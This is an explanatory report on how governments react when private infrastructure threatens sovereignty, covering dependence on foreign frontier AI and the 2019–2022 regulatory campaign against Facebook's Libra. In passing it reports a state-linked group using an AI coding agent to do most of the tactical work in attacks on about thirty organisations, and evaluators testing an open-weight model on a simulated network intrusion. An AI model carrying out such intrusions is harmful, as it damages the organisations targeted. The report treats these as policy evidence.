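# How states react when private AI infrastructure threatens national sovereignty

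## Why private infrastructure can threaten a government's authority

Companies own much of the infrastructure that modern states rely on, such as payment networks, cloud computing and, in the past few years, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier AI. That ownership becomes a political problem when a company starts to decide matters that a government regards as its own, or when a government could not do its job if the service stopped. Governments faced this problem in 2019, when Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it abandoned in 2022 after many governments objected. They now face it with frontier AI, which a small number of firms in the United States and China build and run for customers worldwide.

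### Sovereignty as legal authority and as practical capacity

The core meaning of sovereignty is "supreme authority within a territory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*. Authority is the right to command people and have them obey, which differs from the power to make them comply. It is supreme when nobody else inside the borders outranks the state. A company executive has authority over employees, for example, but is still subject to the law. Sovereignty also means that other states may not interfere in how a state governs itself.

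These are all rights, and a government needs practical means to use them. Sovereignty therefore consists of a state's final authority over its territory and its practical ability to exercise that authority. Many members of the European Union no longer govern their own currencies, but they agreed to that in public treaties that set out what they gave up. A state can also lose the practical ability to exercise its authority without any change in its laws or legal standing.

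*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of access to frontier AI, uses satellite navigation as an example. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments had full legal authority over navigation in their own territory, but they could not keep the signal on if the United States cut it off. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo. Russia and China also built their own, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. GPS belongs to a government, and Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of continued access are even less credible for AI, because the firms that own it have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

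Practical capacity comes in degrees. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, write a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

D is control over data, C over computing infrastructure, M over models, and N over norms, meaning how far the systems reflect local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and reflect what the government cares about. M also rises with the product of D and C, so a country with plenty of data but hardly any computing power gains little control over models from its data. Because somebody has to choose the weights, the formula does not settle how sovereign a country is, but it helps to explain why two governments can disagree about whether the same dependence matters.

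### When a private service becomes infrastructure

Most private services pose no threat to anybody's sovereignty. A service counts as infrastructure only when many people and organisations use it, they have few substitutes, and leaving it would badly disrupt them. A film-streaming service may have millions of users, but a country that lost it could use others, and nothing else would stop working. A maker of specialised machine tools may have no rival but matter to only a handful of factories. An electricity grid meets all three conditions because everyone uses it, there is usually only one, and a factory without power stops at once. Singh and Sengupta point out that electricity and the internet raised the same questions of control that AI raises now. States controlled most early grids, and the internet began as a US government-funded project, but both grew into international networks that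 no single state controls.

The difficulty of leaving an AI supplier is easy to overlook because it grows after the purchase. Haefner (2026) argues in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them, and that once their companies depend on a foreign platform, an overseas government can cut them off. This happened in June 2026, when a US government order led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their production work stopped mid-task. Customers could have moved to another supplier with a year's notice, but the order took effect within days, faster than any procurement process.

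Some officials define sovereignty by how hard it would be to switch suppliers. Nigel Shadbolt, who advises the British government on science and technology, told an October 2026 conference that sovereignty in Europe is "about having the ability to make a choice", according to Shao's (2026) article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty*. On that view, a country can buy foreign AI and remain sovereign as long as it could realistically buy something else.

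### How frontier AI meets the test

Large companies use frontier AI models in software development and security work, and almost every country outside the United States and China gets these models through cloud services and programming interfaces. Of these uses, defence against hacking is the closest to a core task of the state. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. In August 2026 they still considered losing access a future danger, because basic security failings accounted for most successful intrusions, but they expected the danger to grow as models improve.

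Substitutes are scarce because few firms and countries make the leading models. The best-known American ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and the best-known Chinese ones from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The August 2026 update of *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, places 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI in the United States and China. It attributes "virtually all" of the world's top-ranked models to companies from those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the index's April edition, attribute all of the top fifty to them.

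The 90 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, which are large groups of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* gives a somewhat lower estimate, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is less certain because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

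Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, though the data do not cover every owner. Most of this computing power probably does not go to the leading frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, so the figures are a better guide to who could build the next leading model than to who is building one now.

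The closest thing to a substitute is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. No foreign government can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 typically stalled at around step 17, while the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much routine defensive work, such as sorting through logs or reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. A government could therefore replace much of the AI it uses and still have nothing equivalent for the hardest security tasks.

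### Three threats to a government's authority

A firm may set rules that the state thinks only the state should set. Libra raised this fear about money. Harvard International Review's *Silicon States* said that if such a currency took hold, the US Federal Reserve could lose control of the money supply and interest rates, though not for a long time. AI firms do something comparable when they decide which questions a model will answer and what it treats as acceptable, because those decisions apply in every country that uses the model. Singh and Sengupta observe that advice acceptable in one society may be inappropriate in another, and they ask whose values these systems carry and with how much democratic legitimacy. The threat is vaguer for AI than for money because states have long claimed the sole right to issue currency, while few have claimed a right to decide how a machine answers every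 question a citizen might ask.

A firm may also refuse the state a service. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, cited Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which throttled itself when users repeatedly tried to train a smaller "student" model on its answers. The council judged that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek "almost certainly" used this technique, called distillation, to close much of the gap with American models. A firm that blocks distillation makes it harder for other countries to catch up.

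Service can also end because the firm fails. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading AI developers as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings, but expect a buyer would take over a failing one. American developers also have a financial reason not to refuse service, since they earn a growing part of their revenue abroad and would lose it by withdrawing.

The remaining threat comes from another government, which can order the firm to cut off the service even if the firm disagrees. Anthropic said it did not think the concern behind the June 2026 order warranted taking the models offline, but it complied, Newsday (2026) reported. The United States rejected Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the French would not buy models from these companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". The head of the Alan Turing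 Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, concluded that the country needs its own AI, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski connect this threat to the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit their position at the hub of global networks such as financial messaging and the internet. Such a state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch the traffic that passes through, the panopticon effect. In AI, the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. A customer's contract offers little protection, because the firm cannot lawfully supply what its own government has forbidden. China could likewise stop its developers from publishing future models that other countries now count on as insurance against the United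 States.

### Home governments and dependent governments

How exposed a government is to each threat depends on its relationship to the firm that runs the system. A home government has legal authority over that firm. A dependent government is one whose country uses a system run under another state's law. The United States government is the home government for the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the governments of France, India and Britain are dependent governments. China's government is the home government for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

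If a firm refuses a service or oversteps, its home government can respond with an order, a licence condition or a new law. A government that depends on a foreign firm can regulate how people use the product on its own territory, fine the firm for breaking local rules, or ban the product, but it has no law that would make the firm keep supplying it. It also has to worry that the firm's home government, even if friendly, may put its own security first.

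A country can host a data centre on its own soil and still depend on foreign technology. According to *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), Stanford researchers concluded that many "sovereign AI" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give a country more control over location and jurisdiction but leave the underlying technology in American hands. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes a similar split, in which the partner country decides how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, but the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control. The chips, models and cloud infrastructure are each a control point, meaning a licence, supplier, network or facility whose owner or regulator can stop a service.

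Even a home government depends on parts of the AI supply chain in other countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026). Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control everything that goes into frontier AI. Home and dependent governments therefore differ in degree in their control over the supply chain as a whole, but only the home government can order a company to stop providing a finished model.

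### Five ways for governments to react

Governments can respond in five broad ways, and many will combine several. They can ban foreign AI or restrict it so heavily that firms stay away. A home government can control its AI firms through export controls, licences and demands such as the 30 days of early access to new models that a US executive order called for in June 2026. It can also nationalize them, in whole or in part. Governments can build their own AI, and CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union backing such projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. Governments that depend on foreign AI can bargain for access. Some did so in June 2026, when leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge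 US AI models* (2026).

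## How governments stopped Libra, 2019 to 2022

Facebook announced Libra on 18 June 2019 and planned to launch it within a year. Legislators and central bankers objected within days, and the big payment companies pulled out that autumn. The project's remaining members redesigned the currency, then sold the technology to a California bank in January 2022. Neither the US Congress nor the European Union passed a law against Libra in that time. Governments stopped it mostly by pressuring firms it could not operate without, because those firms needed regulators' goodwill for the rest of their business.

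### What Facebook proposed

The Libra Association's *Introducing Libra* (2019) described a currency for billions of people, including the 1.7 billion adults without bank accounts. David Marcus, a former president of PayPal who led the project at Facebook, gave Congress the example of a daughter who sends $200 to her mother abroad. Fees take an average of $14 from such a transfer, and the money can take days to arrive. He said Libra would let her send it from her phone at low cost.

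*Regulating Libra*, by Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner, describes how customers would have bought Libra tokens with ordinary money through an approved exchange. The exchange would supply tokens from its own stock, buy them from other holders, or ask the Libra Association to create more. Only the Association could create or destroy tokens. When it created them, it would add ordinary money of equal value to the Libra Reserve, a pool of bank deposits and short-term government debt. When customers cashed out, it would pay them from the reserve and destroy the tokens. The Association and its members would keep the interest on the reserve. Central banks earn a similar income from issuing money, called seigniorage, and Zetzsche and colleagues saw Facebook's plan to collect it as a move into the state's domain.

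Libra would have followed several currencies, whereas most stablecoins, which are private digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, follow one, usually the dollar. *A regulatory and financial stability perspective on global stablecoins*, an analysis by Adachi, Cominetta and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2020, gives the planned reserve as 50 per cent US dollars, 18 per cent euros, 14 per cent yen, 11 per cent pounds and 7 per cent Singapore dollars. The value of a Libra in any one of these currencies would therefore have moved a little every day. Marcus told Congress that the Association wanted one unit of digital currency for the whole world.

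The Libra Association was based in Geneva, under Swiss law. Facebook and 27 other organisations joined at the start, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber, Spotify and the charity Mercy Corps. The Association planned to have 100 members, each contributing at least $10 million, and Facebook would have one vote. Critics doubted that this would make it independent, because Facebook had invented the currency, recruited the partners and paid for all the work so far, and its subsidiary Calibra would supply a digital wallet inside WhatsApp and Messenger.

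Regulators worried most about Facebook's size, because about 2.4 billion people used its apps. Zetzsche and colleagues compared Libra with M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service that took more than a decade to build its customer base. Libra could have reached a similar scale almost at once. Marcus disputed this, arguing that two billion users would not arrive on the first day because people would have to open a separate Calibra account and upload a government-issued identity document.

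### How Libra could weaken a state's control of money

Monetary sovereignty is a state's power to issue its currency, set monetary policy and regulate money used within its borders. *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019), a report by the G7 Working Group on Stablecoins under the ECB's Benoît Cœuré, explains how a private global currency might erode that power.

The effect on monetary policy begins with interest rates. When a central bank raises them, banks pay more on deposits and charge more for loans, so people save more and borrow less. This works only on money in the central bank's own currency. Suppose that many households kept their savings in a token that passed on the interest from its reserve. The return on those savings would be a weighted average of the rates in the basket:

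r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each w is a currency's share of the reserve and each r is the interest rate in that currency. With the euro at 18 per cent of the reserve, a rise of one percentage point in euro rates would have raised the return on the token by only 0.18 points. A change in Indian or Brazilian rates would have had no direct effect on savings held in the token, because neither country's currency was in the basket.

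Libra's designers planned to keep the interest rather than pay it to holders, which would have made the token unattractive for saving in countries with stable currencies. The G7 Working Group expected people in countries with unstable currencies to hold such tokens anyway, as many already hold dollars. A government whose citizens switch to dollars can at least raise the matter with the US government, but the group pointed out that talks between states are impossible when the issuer is a private association. It also noted that monetary policy would lose little of its effect if people held tokens only for the moment it takes to make a payment, so the danger depended on people saving in Libra.

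Customers would have withdrawn those savings from banks to buy tokens. The reserve might have put some of the money back into banks, but as a few very large deposits from one institution. Banks pay more for such deposits and can lose them overnight, so they might have lent less. Banks in countries outside the basket would have got little or nothing back.

A large theft from a wallet provider could be enough to start a run. Holders who doubted the token would have a reason to cash in before others did, and the Association would have to sell bonds quickly to pay them. The sales would push down bond prices, which would shrink the reserve and give the remaining holders more reason to leave. Libra holders would not have had the government deposit insurance or emergency central bank lending that help contain bank runs. Adachi and colleagues added that a loss of confidence in one emerging market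 could force sales in the advanced economies where the Association kept most of its assets.

Libra could also have helped people get around capital controls, the limits that some governments place on moving money abroad. In a crisis, anyone with a smartphone could have swapped local currency for a token backed by dollars, euros and yen, in effect moving the money out of the country, perhaps before the authorities could react. The G7 Working Group warned that tokens like this could become "a highway for capital outflows".

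### How large the reserve might have become

All these risks grow with the size of the reserve. Adachi and colleagues estimated that size by multiplying Facebook's 2.4 billion users by an average holding per person. Their middle scenario uses the average from Yu'E Bao, a Chinese fund that savers use much like a bank account. It held about €135 billion for 588 million people, or roughly €231 each. If every Facebook user had held that much in Libra, the reserve would have been about €560 billion.

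The euro's 18 per cent share of the reserve would have been about €100 billion. The Association said it would keep at least 80 per cent of the reserve in highly rated government debt due within three months, or about €80 billion of euro debt. Euro area governments had €268.8 billion of such debt outstanding at the end of 2019, so Libra would have owned around 30 per cent of it. In a run, the Association would have had to sell into a market where it was one of the largest holders.

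The lowest scenario uses the average PayPal balance of €64 and gives a reserve of €152.7 billion. The highest uses the average Yu'E Bao balance at its 2018 peak, adjusted for the difference in incomes between China and Europe, and gives €1,220 per person and a reserve of almost €3 trillion. In that scenario, the Association would have needed more short-term euro government debt than existed. Only about 2.4 per cent of euro area households' current account and overnight deposits would have turned into less stable funding, though the economists thought this might be an underestimate. In the euro area, the strain on the government debt market therefore looked more serious than the drain on bank deposits.

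These figures are high because they assume every user of Facebook's apps would have held Libra. The same analysis contains an argument for regulating Libra instead of prohibiting it. If the Association had kept the cash buffers that EU law requires of money market funds, the reserve could have survived most of the runs the economists modelled on past episodes. Selling that much debt at once would still have disrupted markets.

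### Summer 2019: a request leads to a promise

Some officials disliked Libra before it was announced. When Marcus described an early design to Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury Secretary, Mnuchin answered "I hate everything about this", Fortune reported, citing a person familiar with the conversation. Within two weeks of the announcement, the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the French and German central banks and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had all said they would examine the project.

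On 2 July 2019, Democrats on the House Committee on Financial Services, led by its chair, Maxine Waters, asked Facebook and its partners to agree to "a moratorium on any movement forward on Libra" (quoted in Native Finance, *House Democrats Urge Facebook to Halt Plans for Digital Currency*, 2019). They wanted time to hold hearings and consider legislation. They warned that going ahead risked creating "a new Swiss-based financial system that is too big to fail" (quoted in Digital Trends).

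The letter had no legal force, and it was unclear which agency could have enforced a halt. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Examining Facebook's Proposed Cryptocurrency and Its Impact on Consumers* (2020) records the hearing on 17 July, where Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, asked Marcus whether Libra was a security, a commodity or an exchange-traded fund. Marcus thought it might be a commodity under current law but preferred to call it a payment tool. Waters said that the Federal Reserve and other regulators might have no authority over it.

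McHenry thought the Democrats were moving too fast. He was sceptical of Facebook, but he did not think legislators should call for a ban on a proposal just because they did not yet understand it. He also argued that governments could not stop digital currencies in any case. Marcus argued that if the United States did not lead, a digital currency from a country with very different values might take Libra's place.

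Marcus would not agree to a moratorium. Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, asked for a pilot of at most one million users, supervised by the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator, and he would not commit to that either. He promised instead that Facebook would not offer Libra "until we have fully addressed regulators' concerns and received appropriate approvals". In September Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Democratic senators that Libra would not launch anywhere in the world without US regulators' approval.

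These promises gave regulators more power than the letter had. Facebook had made official approval a condition of launching, whether or not the law required it, and Zuckerberg had given American regulators a veto over a launch in any country. Waters's committee also discussed a draft bill to keep large technology platforms out of finance. The bill never became law, but Facebook's promise had much of the effect it would have had.

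### Autumn 2019: the finance ministers and the payment firms

The German and French finance ministers objected to Libra on grounds of principle as well as risk. In July 2019 Germany's Olaf Scholz called issuing a currency a core element of state sovereignty that did not belong in private hands. On 13 September he and France's Bruno Le Maire said in a joint statement that Facebook had failed to convince them that it would properly address the risks to investors, data protection and financial security. They added that "no private entity can claim monetary power", which belongs to nations. *Germany opposes Facebook's Libra currency on grounds of State sovereignty* (Talmon, 2019) reprints the statement in full.

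Of these two objections, Facebook could answer the one about risks with a better design, but the one about monetary power ruled out any private global currency, however safe. DW's *France, Germany reject Facebook's cryptocurrency plan* (2019) reported the statement as an outright rejection, and Le Maire said the same day that France would not allow Libra to develop in the European Union. Talmon, a professor of international law, found it remarkable that a German minister defended monetary sovereignty so firmly, because Germany does not often invoke sovereignty.

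The ministers' leverage over Libra was access to the European market, but they did not yet have a law that let them deny that access. EU rules on electronic money and investment funds apply when a holder has a legal claim on the issuer or its assets. Adachi and colleagues concluded that a token without such a claim might fall outside both sets of rules, even though it did much the same job as the products they cover.

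In the United States, two senators used existing financial supervision to put pressure on Libra's partners. In October 2019 Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the chief executives of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. In the letter to Visa, which appears in Schatz's *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*, they said that Facebook wanted the benefits of financial business without the regulation, and was shifting the risks onto partners that regulators already supervised. They warned that if Visa took part, it could expect close scrutiny "not only on Libra-related payment activities, but on all payment activities".

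The senators had threatened the whole of Visa's existing business, which was worth far more than a share in an experimental currency. Their threat did not depend on what kind of asset Libra was or which agency should regulate it. On 11 October Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay and the Latin American payment firm Mercado Pago withdrew, and the travel company Booking Holdings followed on 14 October. Counting PayPal, a quarter of the original members had left, and 21 organisations signed the Association's charter.

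The senators' letter cannot explain all of these departures. PayPal had left on 4 October, before the senators wrote, and they did not write to eBay, Mercado Pago or Booking Holdings. Visa had said in July that it had signed only a non-binding letter of intent, and that its decision would depend partly on whether the Association could satisfy regulators. US regulators had also asked several of the payment firms how Libra would fit into their anti-money-laundering programmes. The senators probably hastened a decision that the payment firms were already considering.

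The Association said that 1,500 other organisations had applied to join, but the firms it had lost were hard to replace. Marcus had told Congress that Visa and Mastercard were there to speed up acceptance among the merchants they already served. Without a major US payment company, Libra still had Facebook's users, but they would have fewer places to spend it.

### Winter 2019: the G7 and EU statements

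In a report published the same month, the G7 Working Group concluded that no global stablecoin project should begin operating until its developers had adequately dealt with the legal, regulatory and oversight risks. Even then, approval might depend on further requirements and on "core public policy goals", so governments could still refuse a project that had met every technical standard. On 18 October the G20 (2019) welcomed related work by the Financial Stability Board and by the body that sets international standards against money laundering.

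Some observers thought the report left room for stablecoins. ING (2019), a Dutch bank, noted that the group worried less about tokens used for payments than about tokens used to store wealth. Cœuré said that the authorities did not want to ban stablecoins before it was clear how they would operate. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, was blunter, telling the British parliament that month that if regulators could not oversee Libra properly from the start, "it's not going to happen" (Fortune, 2019).

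The European Union adopted the G7's conclusion on 5 December. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Council and Commission statement on "stablecoins"* (2019), governments and the European Commission declared that no global stablecoin should begin operating in the EU until its risks had been adequately identified and addressed. They kept all options open, including measures to prevent risks they could not manage. They also said that recent projects had supplied too little information for them to determine whether existing EU law applied.

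Neither the G7 nor the EU could enforce its declaration as it stood, but the declarations made it hard for Libra to choose its regulator. Otherwise, a global currency could have obtained a licence from one accommodating country and spread from there, which is why Waters had worried about Switzerland. After December 2019, a Swiss licence would not have settled whether Libra could operate in Paris or Berlin. Officials in different countries also agreed that the issuer had to show the token was safe before launch, rather than regulators having to show afterwards that it was dangerous.

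### The 2020 redesign and the move to Washington

In April 2020 the Libra Association published a revised plan, *White Paper v2.0*, with four changes meant to satisfy regulators. It would offer tokens each tied to a single currency alongside the original token, strengthen its checks against financial crime, and add protections to the reserve. It also dropped its plan to eventually let anyone help run the network, limiting that role to approved members.

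The first change dealt most directly with monetary sovereignty. People who used a euro token backed only by euro assets would still have been using euros, so the ECB's interest rates would have applied to the assets behind their money. People in a country whose currency had no token would still have been using foreign money. According to Adachi and colleagues, the multi-currency token survived as a fixed mixture of the single-currency ones, and the new protections for the reserve included notice periods and charges for early withdrawal, both common ways to slow a run.

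The Association was also seeking a payment licence from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. In December 2020 it renamed itself and the currency Diem. Ledger Insights' *David Marcus alleges Janet Yellen nixed Libra/Diem stablecoin* says the Association made increasingly conservative proposals to the Swiss over almost two years and dropped the basket currency. The licence was the control point at this stage. FINMA never granted or formally refused it, because Diem withdrew the application in May 2021.

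Diem then moved its operations from Geneva to Washington and reduced the plan to a single dollar-backed token that Silvergate, a California bank, would issue. This removed most of the original threat to foreign governments, since a dollar token that started in the United States posed a much smaller challenge to the euro or the yen. It also made the project depend almost entirely on the Federal Reserve and the Treasury.

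### Two accounts of the end

In November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a panel of senior US regulators, said that only regulated banks should issue stablecoins used for payments (Fortune, 2022). The panel worried about what might happen if a technology company's large network of users suddenly began to transact in a new currency. It also said that combining an issuer with a large corporation "could lead to an excessive concentration of economic power".

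Diem sold its technology and other assets to Silvergate on 31 January 2022, for $182 million according to Banking Dive. In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey on the Sale*, Levey said that the panel had endorsed many of Diem's core design features and that regulators had given positive feedback on the network. He said that talks with federal regulators had nevertheless made it clear that the project "could not move ahead". He did not name any law that Diem would have broken.

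Marcus gave a fuller account on the social network X in November 2024, calling the project's end "100% a political kill". Digital Money Box's *How The Fed Put a Hit on Facebook's Libra* reproduces most of it. By spring 2021, he wrote, the team had dealt with every regulatory concern and was ready for a limited pilot. Some Federal Reserve governors supported the pilot, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, was prepared to allow it. Marcus heard that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then told Powell that allowing it would be "political suicide" and that she would not back him. Soon afterwards, the Federal Reserve's top lawyer telephoned each participating bank and read out a statement that the Federal Reserve could not stop it from launching, but "we are not comfortable with you doing so".

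Marcus was not present for the conversation with Yellen and told his readers to treat that part with caution. He also had a stake in showing that his product was sound. But he had said much the same in 2022, months after the sale, when he told a conference that the project "was killed for political reasons" (Ledger Insights, *David Marcus slams regulators for politicizing Libra stablecoin*). Levey's statement also fits his account, since Levey described a project that regulators praised on substance but would not allow.

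The accounts differ mainly over whether regulators still had a legitimate concern in 2021. Marcus listed the problems his team had solved, including financial crime, consumer protection and reserve management. He did not mention the regulators' fear of concentrated economic power, which better safeguards could not have removed because it came from Facebook's size. Scholz and Le Maire had raised a similar objection two years earlier. A decision on those grounds is political in that it concerns who should hold power, but that does not make it improper.

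Two further facts count against the idea that the Biden administration killed Diem for partisan reasons. Mnuchin, who served under Donald Trump, had objected to Libra before its launch, and Trump said in July 2019 that Facebook should seek a banking charter if it wanted to become a bank. Facebook had also promised not to launch without approval, so officials could withhold that approval even if Marcus is right that they had run out of legal grounds to stop Diem.

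Marcus's complaint about method is harder to dismiss. If the phone calls happened as he described, the Federal Reserve stopped a project by telling banks it supervises that it was uncomfortable, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court. A bank that ignored the message would have had to deal with the same supervisor on every other matter. The two senators had used the same kind of leverage on Visa in 2019.

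### What other governments achieved and what the United States achieved

The international response changed Libra greatly but did not end it. The Association grew from 21 members in October 2019 to 27 in December 2020, and by Marcus's account it had a finished product a few months later. By then it had given up the global basket and the open network and was a year past its planned launch date. French and German ministers, the G7 and the EU can claim much of the credit for these changes and the delay, since they had made clear that the original version would not be welcome in some of the world's largest markets.

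The payment firms' withdrawal is harder to credit to international cooperation. The documented pressure came from American senators and regulators, who had leverage because Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe were American companies. The G7 report appeared only after those firms had left. Foreign criticism made the project look riskier to them, but a French minister could not have threatened Visa's American business.

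The American refusal ended the project, and the United States did not need other governments' help to do this. A dollar token for American users did not require French or German consent. If the Federal Reserve had approved the pilot in 2021, Diem could probably have launched in the United States and then argued with the Europeans about access to their market. Cooperation between governments had mattered more in 2019, because a global currency based in Geneva could have sought a friendlier regulator if the large economies had disagreed. Cooperation also helped push the project towards the United States, since a Swiss licence was less useful once the EU had set its own conditions.

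The effects of American and foreign opposition are difficult to separate completely, because the United States belonged to the G7 and its officials shared many of the Europeans' fears. The evidence from 2021 is clearer, because the United States still refused to approve the project after foreign objections had lost most of their force. European governments never had to test whether they could keep out a dollar token that the United States had approved and Facebook offered in WhatsApp.

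## How governments treated private money before and after Libra

Facebook never issued any Libra, so governments could stop the project without taking money away from anyone. Most private currencies were already in daily use when governments restricted them. In the mid-nineteenth century, hundreds of private banks in Britain and well over a thousand in the United States printed their own notes. Britain capped these notes and waited for them to disappear, and the United States offered banks a federal licence and then taxed the notes of banks that did not take one, but neither government banned them outright. Since 2019 the European Union and the United States have both passed laws that license private digital money, and the American law covers a token much like the one that US officials kept Diem (Libra's later name) from launching.

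### Why states want to control money

Single national currencies are fairly recent. The political scientist Eric Helleiner, in *The Making of National Money* (2003), describes how foreign coins circulated widely in most countries before the nineteenth century. Governments could not replace them until factories could make uniform, hard-to-forge coins and notes and the state was strong enough to police their use. Helleiner found that governments wanted national currencies in order to build national markets, manage the economy, raise revenue and strengthen national identity.

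The political scientist Benjamin Cohen argued in *The Geography of Money* (1998) that governments never gained full control of money. Strong currencies such as the dollar spread across borders and partly replace weak ones in their home countries. He saw governments as competing for users of their currencies, much as firms compete for customers. On this view, Libra would have been a new competitor for governments, most of which were already losing users to the dollar.

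In *Denationalisation of Money* (1976), the economist Friedrich Hayek proposed letting private banks issue competing currencies. He argued that governments cause inflation because citizens have no other money to turn to. If people had a choice, he argued, they would hold the currencies that kept their value, and a bank that issued too much would lose its customers. The usual objection is Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good. Hayek replied that this happens only when the law fixes the exchange rate between the two, because people then spend the bad money and hoard the good.

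Stablecoins are a partial test of Hayek's idea, since private firms have issued them worldwide for more than a decade. These firms compete, but about 99 per cent of stablecoins by value are pegged to the US dollar. Customers have so far wanted a more convenient form of state money, and hardly anyone has adopted a private currency with its own unit of value.

The economist Gary Gorton and the legal scholar Jeffery Zhang explain in *Taming Wildcat Stablecoins* (2021) why private money has tended to lose out. Money works well when people accept it at face value with "no questions asked" about who issued it. American bank notes failed this test before the Civil War. A New York shopkeeper would accept a distant bank's note only at a discount that depended on the bank's distance and apparent soundness. The notes were also vulnerable to runs, as Libra would have been. Gorton and Zhang conclude that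 governments should either bring private issuers into the insured banking system or require them to back their tokens fully with safe assets.

Others think this history is too harsh on private banks. The economists Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber (1983) studied American states that had let almost anyone open a note-issuing bank. About half of those banks closed, but fewer than one in six failed to repay their noteholders in full. This weakens the case that private notes were ruinous, but does not show that they were convenient.

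Katharina Pistor, a law professor who testified to Congress about Libra in July 2019, argues in *The Code of Capital* (2019) that people hold private money because they believe they can exchange it for state money at face value. In a panic they all try to do so at once, and only a state can create enough money to pay them. Private issuers therefore depend on the state even when they try to escape it.

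The fall and recovery of the stablecoin USDC in March 2023 closely fit Pistor's account. Circle, the American firm that issues USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC, which was supposed to be worth a dollar, fell below 90 cents. It recovered within days, after the US government promised to protect all the bank's depositors.

### Britain caps private notes, 1844

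Sir Robert Peel's government restricted private money gradually. Peel and his allies believed that banks caused booms and crashes by issuing too many notes, so the Bank Charter Act of 1844 barred any new bank in England and Wales from issuing them. The 279 banks that already issued notes could continue, but none could exceed its average circulation over twelve weeks that spring. Together they had about £8.6 million in notes.

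A bank permanently lost its right to issue notes if it failed, stopped issuing them or merged into a larger bank. The Bank of England could then take over two-thirds of the lapsed amount. The Bank could issue £14 million of notes against government debt and other securities, and had to hold gold or silver against every note beyond that.

Private notes then disappeared in England as banks merged. The last English firm to issue them, Fox, Fowler and Company of Somerset, lost the right when Lloyds Bank took it over in 1921, 77 years after the Act. Existing issuers could easily accept the terms because the same law protected them from new competitors. Parliament set looser rules for Scotland and Ireland in 1845, and several commercial banks in Scotland and Northern Ireland still issue notes, which they must back with Bank of England money.

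Peel's law covered notes but not bank deposits. Private bank money kept growing as deposits, which customers increasingly spent by cheque. The government also had to suspend the limit on the Bank of England's notes in the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866 so that the Bank could lend freely.

### The United States licenses and taxes, 1863 to 1866

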